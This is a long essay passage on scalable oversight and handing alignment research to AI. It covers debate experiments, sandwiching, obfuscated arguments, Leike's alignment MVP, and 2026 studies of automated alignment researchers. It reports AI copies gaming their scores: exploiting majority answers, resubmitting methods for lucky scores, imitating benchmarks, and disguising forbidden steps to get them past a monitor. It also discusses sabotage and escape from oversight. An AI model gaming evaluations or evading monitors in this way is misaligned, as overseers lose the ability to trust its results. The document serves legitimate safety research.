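The large gains come from a comparison that is not quite equal, because the judge normally chose among ten digits but chose between only two when the liar had to name one. On the other hand, the liar won if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. Debate still helped when the liar named no digit and the judge could again choose any of the ten. This is good evidence that an honest debater can have an advantage when the judge sees too little. But a person judging alignment research may not understand every statement, a difficulty the judge in this experiment did not have with the pixels.

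Irving and colleagues took this worry seriously. They imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one small inference, and the judge has to decide whether it is valid without knowing what most of the words mean. People also tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. Many good judgements weigh several kinds of evidence together, but a debate follows one line of argument at a time.

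### Two tests with people in 2022

At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler kind of help in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. People looked for faults in short summaries of longer texts, some alone and others with eight criticisms from a language model. Those who saw the criticisms found about 50 per cent more faults.

More criticisms might only have meant more bad ones, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-notice flaw. Evaluators found that flaw 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71 per cent of the criticisms made with help to be valid, and 73 per cent of those made without it, so the help did not make evaluators much less accurate. Evaluators with help still missed the planted flaw more than half the time, and reliable research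 would need a much better checker.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that this gap narrowed as models grew. A model may therefore detect flaws in a piece of work that it does not explain, and a person who relies on its criticisms would not learn about them.

The evaluators could have read the summarized texts in full. Cotra had proposed "sandwiching" to study harder cases, where the evaluators lack knowledge or skills. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts judge the result at the end. The ordinary people are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a more capable system, except that the experts can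 tell whether they succeeded.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). Participants could ask a chat model about exam questions, or about a 5,000-word story they had only five minutes to read.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
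| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, even though the model often made mistakes. Participants learned to ask about each possible answer separately and to restart the conversation when they suspected an error. For the story, they asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the text.

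The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which methods worked. Bowman and colleagues also excluded two of the ten participants, who did so well alone that they didn't need the model. Excluding them was reasonable because sandwiching requires people who lack the model's knowledge, but it made it harder to see cases where the model failed to help.

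The confident mistakes are more worrying, because a company would be most likely to act on confident answers. When the group's vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, the answer was right only 81 per cent of the time.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The most serious objection to debate came from researchers who were trying to make it work. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. One tactic was to use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning helped. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, which would have no information about the rest of the debate.

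They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater presents a long argument with a few false steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the false steps are. If the argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it is prime picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also factor the number. The method that worked for counting primes fails here because Bob cannot tell which half contains the error.

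If a judge rejects any long argument that the other side insists contains a mistake, a dishonest debater can defeat an honest argument by insisting the same thing. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step looks right, and a debater who says it contains a mistake. The judge could easily spot the trick with RSA-2048, but Barnes and Christiano could construct less obvious ones for all the physics questions they studied.

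This greatly weakens the comparison with PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. MA resembles NP, except that the checker may use random numbers and has a small chance of error. In theory, debate then lets the judge verify little more than a written proof would.

The problem matters especially for research that relies on experience. An expert may have good reason to be 90 per cent confident in an answer but be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Similarly, an AI that has seen thousands of training runs might be right that a method is dangerous, even though any explanation people could follow would be too long to check.

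### Replies to the objection

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents debate designs that let the honest side win with limited computation. This removes the unrealistic assumption in the 2018 result, but the honest side must still be able to work through the argument the judge will examine. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is a serious limit because an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version a person can judge is too long for the AI to produce.

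In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Alice divides her argument into smaller claims, and her opponent, Bob, estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to name the false one. Suppose there are 1,000 claims, one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a probability of 0.999. Alice must then challenge one of his estimates as too high or too low, but she can't tell which one to challenge, so not knowing where the flaw is no longer helps her.

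The guarantee assumes that small changes in the estimates would not reverse the conclusion. An honest argument in which all 1,000 steps have to be right does not meet that condition, because lowering the probability of each step from 1 to 0.999 can make the conclusion much less likely. The method can stop a dishonest debater from winning with such an argument, but it may also stop an honest one.

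*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes this limit precise by identifying exactly which problems a debate can solve efficiently when it splits a question into parts. Its measure roughly reflects how many separate groups of sub-answers could each reverse the conclusion if they were wrong. In its new protocol, Bob only has to understand which parts of the argument matter most, not which ones are false. The limit applies when the debaters can learn about the judge's opinions only by asking, so debates might be able to solve more problems with a better model of human judgement.

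If these results are a good guide, people should prefer research whose conclusions would hold despite a few mistakes, such as a safety case with several independent lines of evidence. Some important arguments about alignment may not come in that form.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Experiments on oversight have given mixed results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared debate with a single AI adviser arguing for one answer. Judges were more accurate with debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

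*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested when debate helps, using code and logic problems whose answers a program could verify. For debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. Some judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and one independent criticism gave most of the benefit. A single criticism is close to the help that Saunders and colleagues gave their evaluators, and it takes much less computation than a full debate.

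People may also make better judges than some AI models. In one setting in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. How well AI models judge matters because people could not judge the output of ten thousand AI researchers by themselves.

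*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreements together instead of trying to win a debate. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better than with debate, but two stronger groups of judges did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. Cooperation seems risky if the advisers might be misaligned, because two with the same hidden aim could agree on a false answer.

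Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, but research proposals have none and are easy to misjudge. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from human experts and some from a language model, and reviewers scored the ideas before and after. The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures afterward. The reviewers had overrated the model's ideas when they saw only the proposals.

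AI judges have similar trouble. *HindSight* (2026) compared 200 AI-generated ideas with papers that researchers published later, and found that AI judges overrated ideas that merely sounded novel. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), blind review put AI proposals only 4 points below human papers on presentation but 20 points below on expected success. Only carrying out the proposals would show whether those scores were right.

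*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a review of AI's use across the research process, concludes that AI systems are better at producing research-like work than at verifying it. This suggests that a company could get many more plausible papers before it had a checker able to tell which were good. The finding does not refute the premise that research is easier to check than to do, because that premise compares checking with producing good research.

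For experimental research, the company can try the ideas that pass the checker, though this uses up some of its lead. If 8 per cent of those ideas are good and a team needs a month to try each one, finding a good one will take about a year on average. If the checker passes a tenth as many bad ideas, it will take about two months. Trials are less useful for testing an argument about how a far more capable system will behave, because the decisive trial would require building that system.

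## The research assistant as the first goal of alignment

A developer may not have to settle arguments about far more capable systems itself. It could align only its next system, well enough to hand it the rest of the research, including the harder cases. The developer would then need a method for a system it can study, test and retrain before it needs one for systems that don't exist yet.

### Christiano's standard of success

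In a 2018 interview about amplification, Christiano said he expected the person's role to be minimal by the end of training. He also argued that if people refuse to hand over decisions and always reject what they don't understand, they permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do for them. For example, an AI might recommend a design for a particle accelerator and support it with physics that nobody can follow. People could either approve the design and see how it turns out, or reject it.

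A year later, Christiano described a modest standard of success. According to Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, he wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built it, but did not require that all future intelligences be aligned. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that MIRI's standard was a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence.

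Christiano thought a small step was probably manageable. He found it likely that people could, if they tried, breed animals that were slightly smarter than humans and also friendly and docile. This is a reason for hope about the first successor, but not about the whole series. As in Armstrong's chain, the risk builds up with each step unless later generations do better than humans did. They might, since they would be more capable and could use earlier results, but their successors would be more capable too.

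### Leike's minimal viable product

In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that customers can use. Leike, then at OpenAI, borrowed the term for *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an essay he published on 29 March 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. His product, the alignment MVP, is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. His argument has five premises:

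1. A solution for all future systems may lie beyond what humans can find, so researchers who aim for it directly may fail.
2. A system no smarter than the best human experts would be enough, because machines can work much faster than people and try more things in parallel.
3. The research is mainly short of talented people. Automation would let an organisation turn computing power, and therefore money, into progress on alignment.
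4. People can recognise a good alignment proposal, perhaps with help from AI they trust.
5. The system needs less alignment than a general-purpose one. It doesn't have to act in the world or use the open internet, and it doesn't have to tell people everything it knows, as long as some of what it tells them is helpful.

If all of these are true, people may not need fundamentally new ideas about alignment before they start. Leike thought existing methods, such as training on human feedback and recursive reward modelling, might be enough for the first system.

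The second and third premises call for different kinds of help. Leike asked what the best of a million ideas from a future model would look like. But he also wrote that his field had more promising projects than people to pursue them. More ideas alone would not relieve that shortage, so the system would also have to carry out projects.

The fifth premise is right about ideas the system withholds, but not about errors in the work it hands over. Withholding nine good ideas in ten slows the research down, but a system that slips one subtly harmful method into its successor's training could do lasting damage, even if the rest of its work is excellent. A "sufficiently aligned" system therefore still has to be honest about the work it hands over.

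Leike defended the fourth premise by arguing that if people can't recognise good proposals even with AI assistance, they will also fail to adopt good proposals from other people. One commenter on the essay answered that human authors may make honest mistakes but seldom design unsafe proposals to look safe, so readers already rely on the author's alignment. Readers can't rely on this with an AI trained to win approval. Another commenter suggested training the AI to imitate existing alignment research instead, which would remove the incentive to fool a reviewer and still speed up the work.

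The most detailed reply on that page welcomed the goal but gave reasons for people to keep doing alignment research themselves:

- AI systems may be worse at some parts of the work, so human effort could still matter there.
- People who are good at alignment research are better able to tell what counts as progress, which they need to know to train an AI to do it.
- Some results depend on a long series of earlier ones, and extra copies can't shorten the series much.
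- If alignment turns out to be insoluble, people need to find out early enough to avoid dangerous kinds of AI altogether.

The reply put getting good alignment research out of early AI systems at about the same importance as doing the research directly.

### Faster alignment research and faster AI

Leike himself named one main downside, which is that a system close in design to the alignment MVP might speed up AI in general more than it speeds up alignment. This is because much of the daily work in experimental alignment research, such as writing code and training models, is the same as in other machine-learning research. By the time AI contributed significantly to alignment, it could already be automating the research that makes AI more capable.

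He answered that this would probably happen anyway. He thought the automation of machine-learning research depended mostly on how capable models were, in which case work on an alignment MVP would not change the overall rate of progress.

That may clear the project of blame, but alignment could still be solved too late. Suppose that at the human pace of research, alignment is ten years away and dangerous systems are five years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, alignment takes one year and dangerous systems arrive in six months. If alignment research speeds up only fivefold, it takes two years.

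| Speed-up of alignment research | Speed-up of other AI research | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 years |
| 10 times | 10 times | 6 months |
| 5 times | 10 times | 18 months |

In this example, automation makes the necessary delay much shorter and so much easier for a company with a small lead to accept, but somebody still has to delay. Leike's essay did not ask for a slowdown, and the plan works without one only if alignment research speeds up enough to finish first.

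### OpenAI adopts the goal

Five months later, the alignment MVP was part of OpenAI's official strategy. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, divides the strategy into three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI, and training them to do alignment research.

OpenAI's hopes for the system had also grown. In March, Leike had wanted it to speed up alignment research. In August, OpenAI wanted it to make "faster and better alignment research progress than humans can" and hoped to hand over almost all the intellectual work to it. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing what the AI produced.

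OpenAI expected this to be feasible because the system would need human-level ability only in the fields that alignment research uses. Language models looked especially suitable because they had learned a great deal about human values from the internet and could do much of the research by writing or programming. They also did not pursue goals of their own unless somebody made them into agents.

The tools of 2022 were far from this. OpenAI had a model that summarised book chapters so that people could judge a summary of the whole book, another that looked up quotations on the web to help check facts, and the critique model that helped evaluators find flaws. OpenAI named three of its systems as possible foundations for a research assistant but said they were not yet capable enough. Commenters on Leike's essay suggested using language models to draft alignment theory or run experiments, and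 mentioned Elicit, a research assistant that Ought was building.

OpenAI listed serious weaknesses in its own plan. It was investing too little in research on robustness and on how models work internally. Using AI to help with evaluation could magnify small biases in the assistant. Lessons from the models of 2022 might not carry over if AI changed abruptly, and a model able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use unless it was properly aligned. OpenAI did not propose a delay to address any of these weaknesses. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), published that December, defended the plan against common objections.

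In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to pursue this goal, with Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as its leaders. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years by building a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and having it solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to use AI to help judge difficult work, search automatically for bad behaviour in the resulting model, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its methods caught them.

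Leike said that year that people only needed to know how to align the next generation of AI systems, not yet a system vastly smarter than themselves. This is close to Christiano's 2019 standard, but adds a date.

The team did not last long enough to test the plan. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike moved to Anthropic.

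### A search for better supervision

The first substantial results came from Anthropic in 2026, on problems chosen because a computer could score the answers. For Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with help from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the training recovers:

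(strong model after weak supervision − weak model) / (best possible strong model − weak model).

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The copies of Claude recovered 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The result held up less well outside the conversations on which the copies had developed their methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, while the second best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made programming worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The test covered only one idea with a simple scoring method, so this is weak evidence against the approach. Still, the copies seem to have exploited features of the models and data they worked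 on.

Some copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and instructed the strong model to choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

### Ten measurable failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

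Five copies worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, in a repeated cycle:

1. A copy reads a survey of earlier research and the results that the other copies have posted.
2. It chooses a training method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any results.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or imitate a stronger model.
4. The copy trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
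5. A separate program scores the model, and the copy posts the result.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. For each benchmark, the program calculated what share of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed. A model that rises from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 0.45 of a possible 0.60, or 75 per cent. The program then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. If a method closes 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63 per cent but the geometric mean is 43 per cent. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

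The copies improved the scores on all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap according to Anthropic's own summary. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the copies had never seen, and the methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than the baseline on almost every version of Petri, a tool that tests models in adversarial conversations. The variety of benchmarks mattered, because methods that the copies developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

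Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people proposed anything, and took an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the automated methods. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, people had up to eight hours to write a proposal but could not see its score and revise it, while each automated result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated its score. Still, a copy of Claude costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, so a developer might reasonably choose the 150 attempts.

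Human guidance added little. Results were similar in the 30 runs where a copy began with one of the human ideas and the 30 where it chose its own direction. This fits Leike's hope that automation would relieve the shortage of researchers. However, people had already decided which failures mattered, and every benchmark had been extensively validated before the search began. Those tasks also need skilled people, and the experiment did not reduce that work.

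The copies' results also supported Leike's guess that an alignment researcher could manage without the open internet. Removing internet access had no detectable effect on the work on sycophancy, but removing the survey of earlier research reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Chen and colleagues ran each condition once, so the comparison is only suggestive.

They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, a copy resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the monitor. None of the 39 became a reported result. That is reassuring about these copies, which often revealed their intentions in their written reasoning and were not trying hard to escape detection. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared their blind spots.

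### A weaker model trains a stronger one

For the handover to continue, each system has to help align one more capable than itself. Chen and colleagues tried a small step of this kind by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to align, one that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, and Opus 4.8 scores 158.

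Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score across the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the two are less alike than that comparison suggests, because Anthropic's full training has to cover much more than ten failures. Sonnet 5 was also optimising its score on Petri, which had served as a separate test in the main experiments, so the 65 per cent is weaker evidence that the improvement would carry over to other situations. No one checked whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Even so, this is an instance of what Leike proposed, because a weaker system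 improved the behaviour of a slightly stronger one, as judged by a measure that people supplied.

### Research without a score

The same Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave it the central questions of two unpublished research papers. One was about the personalities language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model had changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use for each question, and processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

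They rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper received a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents used less than half of their budget for model use.

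AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the study. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called an agent's step from a few failed signals to a general negative conclusion "a huge leap".

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. But a second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed nearly all the same weaknesses on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

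Anthropic had suggested in April that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Its experiments support this where a program can identify the best result. The open-ended studies had no such program, so the agents needed taste to decide when an idea had failed and when the evidence was good enough. The alignment MVP of 2022 therefore now partly exists. A developer with a good test can hand over the search for a better training method, but can't yet rely on these agents to choose the question and judge the answer.

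### From good results to a safe successor

A developer also has to decide whether all the results together justify building or using the next system. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this decision could go badly wrong even if the AIs doing the research have no hidden aims. The research may contain errors that nobody notices, which may lead people to confidently deploy a misaligned system. If the research failed outright, they would know that they had no solution.

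Suppose a new system has a hidden aim, and five studies look for it. Each has a one-in-five chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But suppose they all rely on the same way of provoking bad behaviour, which has a one-in-ten chance of not working on the new system. Then the probability that all five miss the aim is at least 1 in 10. Even if each study reported its result accurately, a developer who treated them as independent would be far too confident.

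Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, expect this problem to be worse with automated research. Copies of one model share training and assumptions, and they can produce far more studies than people can compare. They may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. One example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test.

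Human researchers make correlated mistakes too, and in most sciences later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because the experiment that exposes the mistake may be the deployment of a dangerous system. Their argument is most convincing for the last steps towards very powerful AI. A mistaken assessment of a system like today's could still do harm, but developers would often have a chance to learn from it.

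Chen and colleagues raise a further difficulty that makes Leike's downside more pressing. Their method depends on quick tests, but some failures may appear only after an AI has worked by itself for days. Feedback on capability is easier to get, so capability could improve faster than alignment even if AI does both kinds of research. One processor can try about 17,500 methods in a year if each training run takes half an hour, but only 52 if each trial takes a week. A developer can buy more processors to run trials in parallel, but it still has to wait for each result when the next experiment depends on it.

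## Whether a system can be useful for alignment before it is dangerous

While a developer waits for slow experiments, it has to keep working with its current system. That is safe only if there is a range of ability in which a system can already add a great deal to alignment research but can't yet defeat its overseers. Plans to hand the research to AI depend on such a range, and in 2021 and 2022 several longtime alignment researchers disagreed about whether it exists.

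The range runs from the capability level at which a system becomes useful for alignment research to the level at which it becomes dangerous. A system is dangerous in this sense if its overseers could not detect misbehavior in time and stop it. Below that level, it can still lie, break rules or cause expensive damage. The dangerous level therefore depends partly on the overseers, since a laboratory with good monitoring and secure computers can safely use a more capable system than a careless laboratory can.

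### How wide the range has to be

A slowdown at roughly human level makes sense only if there is a range of capability in which systems are useful for alignment research but not yet dangerous, the developer can recognise when its systems are in that range, and they stay in it long enough to do the research.

Suppose a developer's systems would take ten months to go from useful to dangerous at full speed, and its only rival is six months behind and will not stop. If the developer stops between the two levels, it gets 16 months of help from its systems before the rival's become dangerous. If the two levels are only two months apart, it gets eight months of help. If systems become dangerous before they become useful, the developer has to stop before it has useful help, and its human staff have six months to work on alignment without it.

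A developer can recognise a useful system fairly easily, because good research shows up in the results. Predicting when the system will become dangerous is harder, since the first clear sign might be a successful escape. If the developer's tests can be wrong by three months of progress in either direction, it has to stop when they show three months left, which may be six months too early. If the system becomes useful ten months before it becomes dangerous, the developer loses some useful ability by stopping then, but if the gap is only two months, it may have to stop well before the system is any use.

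Gordon Worley (2021), in *Bootstrapped Alignment*, reached the idea of such a range by elimination. He started from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people care about once they optimise it hard enough. He concluded that any method that optimises for alignment, including debate, will eventually fail under enough pressure. He thought giving up AI was unrealistic, and nobody knew how to design an AI that was provably aligned from the start. The remaining option was to build a "weakly" aligned AI, one that has not been optimised hard enough to become catastrophic, and use it to work out strong alignment.

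Worley disliked his own conclusion. He feared that developers might overshoot the safe level of ability and probably wouldn't realise it. His argument also gives a reason to want a limited system without showing that one could invent the strong kind of alignment. If that takes more optimisation than the limit allows, his last option fails too.

### Does alignment research need dangerous abilities?

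In September 2021, Yudkowsky discussed this question with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in written conversations that MIRI later published. Ngo was less pessimistic, partly because he expected AIs to do most of the alignment work at some point. He suggested using an early advanced AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can.

Yudkowsky replied that this was among the most dangerous jobs to give it. He would sooner use a superintelligence to engineer microscopic machines, which he also considered lethally dangerous, because solving alignment seemed to require it to write AI code and model human psychology in tremendous detail. (He asked readers not to present any of his replies as his main argument, since he says different things to people with different doubts.)

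Ngo thought that solving intellectual problems differed from achieving things in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world, and compared the two abilities to driving red cars and blue cars. He argued that nobody can train a system to drive red cars well without also making it able to drive blue ones, and that at best the system might refuse to. Likewise, he expected a system good at research to be good at gaining power, because both rely on the same patterns of thought, such as finding steps that lead to a distant result.

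They made more headway by comparing particular kinds of work:

| Kind of work | What it requires | Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a given theorem, for a program to check | A search for steps that lead to a proof | A system could plausibly far surpass people without pursuing goals in the world |
| Explaining data that the system had no part in collecting | Hypotheses about the real world | More dangerous than mathematics, maybe less than active science |
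| Designing experiments | Choosing actions for their consequences | More dangerous again |
| Solving alignment | AI code and human psychology | More dangerous than engineering microscopic machines |

Yudkowsky said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem could save the world, he would immediately start building a system to produce it. But he knew of no way to save the world with the safer kinds of work alone.

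Ngo thought the dangerous ability came in degrees. A system might be able to reason a little about how to affect the world, just as it might have a short memory. If developers trained it on experiments lasting a few hours or days, it might analyse the results very well but lose track of what it was doing after a week. He added that evolution had optimised human brains very little for science and a great deal for seeking power, so a machine trained for science might have the opposite strengths.

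Yudkowsky granted that limits like a short memory were sensible precautions, but did not think they would make the problem safe. He mentioned a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) that then handled about 4,000. He also argued that the amount of an ability matters less than having it at all. In the sixteenth century, making one mRNA vaccine would have been nearly as hard as making a hundred million.

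The vaccine comparison fits tasks where nearly all the difficulty lies in the first success. Long-term planning may not be such a task. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 ran experiments well, but one soon abandoned its longer plan. Such a system can plan an experiment without being able to pursue a secret aim for a year.

Past progress in AI offers some support to both Ngo and Yudkowsky. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo observed that AI had met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. Yudkowsky pointed to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that was simpler in design and more general in ability than even he had predicted. Ngo accepted this as evidence that abilities go together, but noted that GPT-3 could do many reasoning tasks without much sign of pursuing goals. Yudkowsky thought this was because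 it had memorised many shallow patterns, and he doubted that larger versions would become truly general by memorising such patterns.

Ngo also suggested a system that only writes plans for imaginary situations. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be noticeably less dangerous, if developers could build it. But if somebody described the real world to it, it would produce a plan for the real world, and the plan itself would be the source of danger. A research assistant that cannot act by itself could pose the same danger, because the developer's staff would carry out its recommendations.

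### Safe but useless

In June 2022, Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin*, set out the objection in a stronger form. It depends on what the AI is supposed to be useful for:

1. Two years after the leading developer can build an AI able to destroy the world, five others will be able to.
2. A system that is safe because it is weak does nothing to stop them.
3. Stopping them takes a system that can do things people could not work out for themselves.
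4. People therefore cannot foresee all the effects of what it proposes, so they cannot make it safe by checking its plan first.

He concluded that no act is both weak enough to be safe and powerful enough to prevent the disaster. He wrote that a developer who only wants a harmless AI could use a sponge, but the sponge would not stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

Christiano (2022) replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He rejected the assumption that a single decisive act has to end the danger. He argued that aligned systems could reduce it by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and by using up opportunities that an unaligned AI might have exploited to grow. He also thought Yudkowsky was much too confident that people could not check an AI's contributions, because checking work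 is far easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development.

Christiano expected AI systems to become useful for alignment gradually. They would generate ideas, notice problems with them and propose changes, in small ways at first, well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could double it, he thought they would probably be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

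A system can therefore be useful for alignment even if it can't help stop rivals. If it helps find a method that is cheap and clearly works, rivals have their own reasons to adopt it, because few want to lose control of their machines. But if the method is expensive or hard to understand, some rivals will go ahead without it, and Yudkowsky's objection mostly applies again.

Even very weak AI already helps a little. In *Utilizing AI for alignment*, Eli pointed out that researchers who search for papers on Google are using a language model called BERT. Yudkowsky could accept this without changing his mind, because a search engine saves researchers time on work they already know how to do, and he doubted that a safe system could do the work they don't yet know how to do.

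Nate Soares of MIRI, who had moderated the 2021 conversations, saw a similar difficulty in other researchers' plans. In July 2022 he wrote about a proposal to train a second system to report what the first one knows, including any thoughts of deception. He argued that understanding an alien mind would itself take a lot of ability, quite plausibly of a kind that people will first get from dangerous systems. He was equally doubtful about Drexler's proposal to divide the work among narrow AI services. He thought either the services would lack the heart of intelligence and be irrelevant, or one of them would have enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem.

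Soares wrote the other side's lines himself and warned that he might have misrepresented that side's view. His dilemma is a useful test for a vague plan, because the planner must say how capable each part has to be in order to answer it. But it leaves out the possibility of a service that is quite good at research and only slightly dangerous. The two sides disagree about whether such a service can exist, and the dilemma cannot settle that.

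A system might write excellent code for interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, but have poor strategic judgement. It could build a tool in a day that would take a specialist a month, yet overlook the other side's obvious moves when planning a negotiation. Such a system is easy to imagine on Ngo's account, because its developers would have trained it on a great deal of code and very little strategy. On Yudkowsky's account, a few alterations may be enough to give it strategic ability.

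A developer could look for that hidden ability by training a copy of the system in strategy, under tight security. If a week of training makes the copy a good strategist, the original was already close to the dangerous level, but if months of training barely help, the two abilities are separate in this system. Either way, people would have to decide which tools to build and what the results mean, because the system lacks the judgement to do so.

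### Would the system sabotage the work?

A system too weak to escape its overseers' control could still ruin their research. It might report that a dangerous training method is safe, or build a tool that never detects a particular kind of deception. Either would take much less ability than escaping, so knowing how capable a system must be to escape is not enough for a developer to decide when to trust its research assistant.

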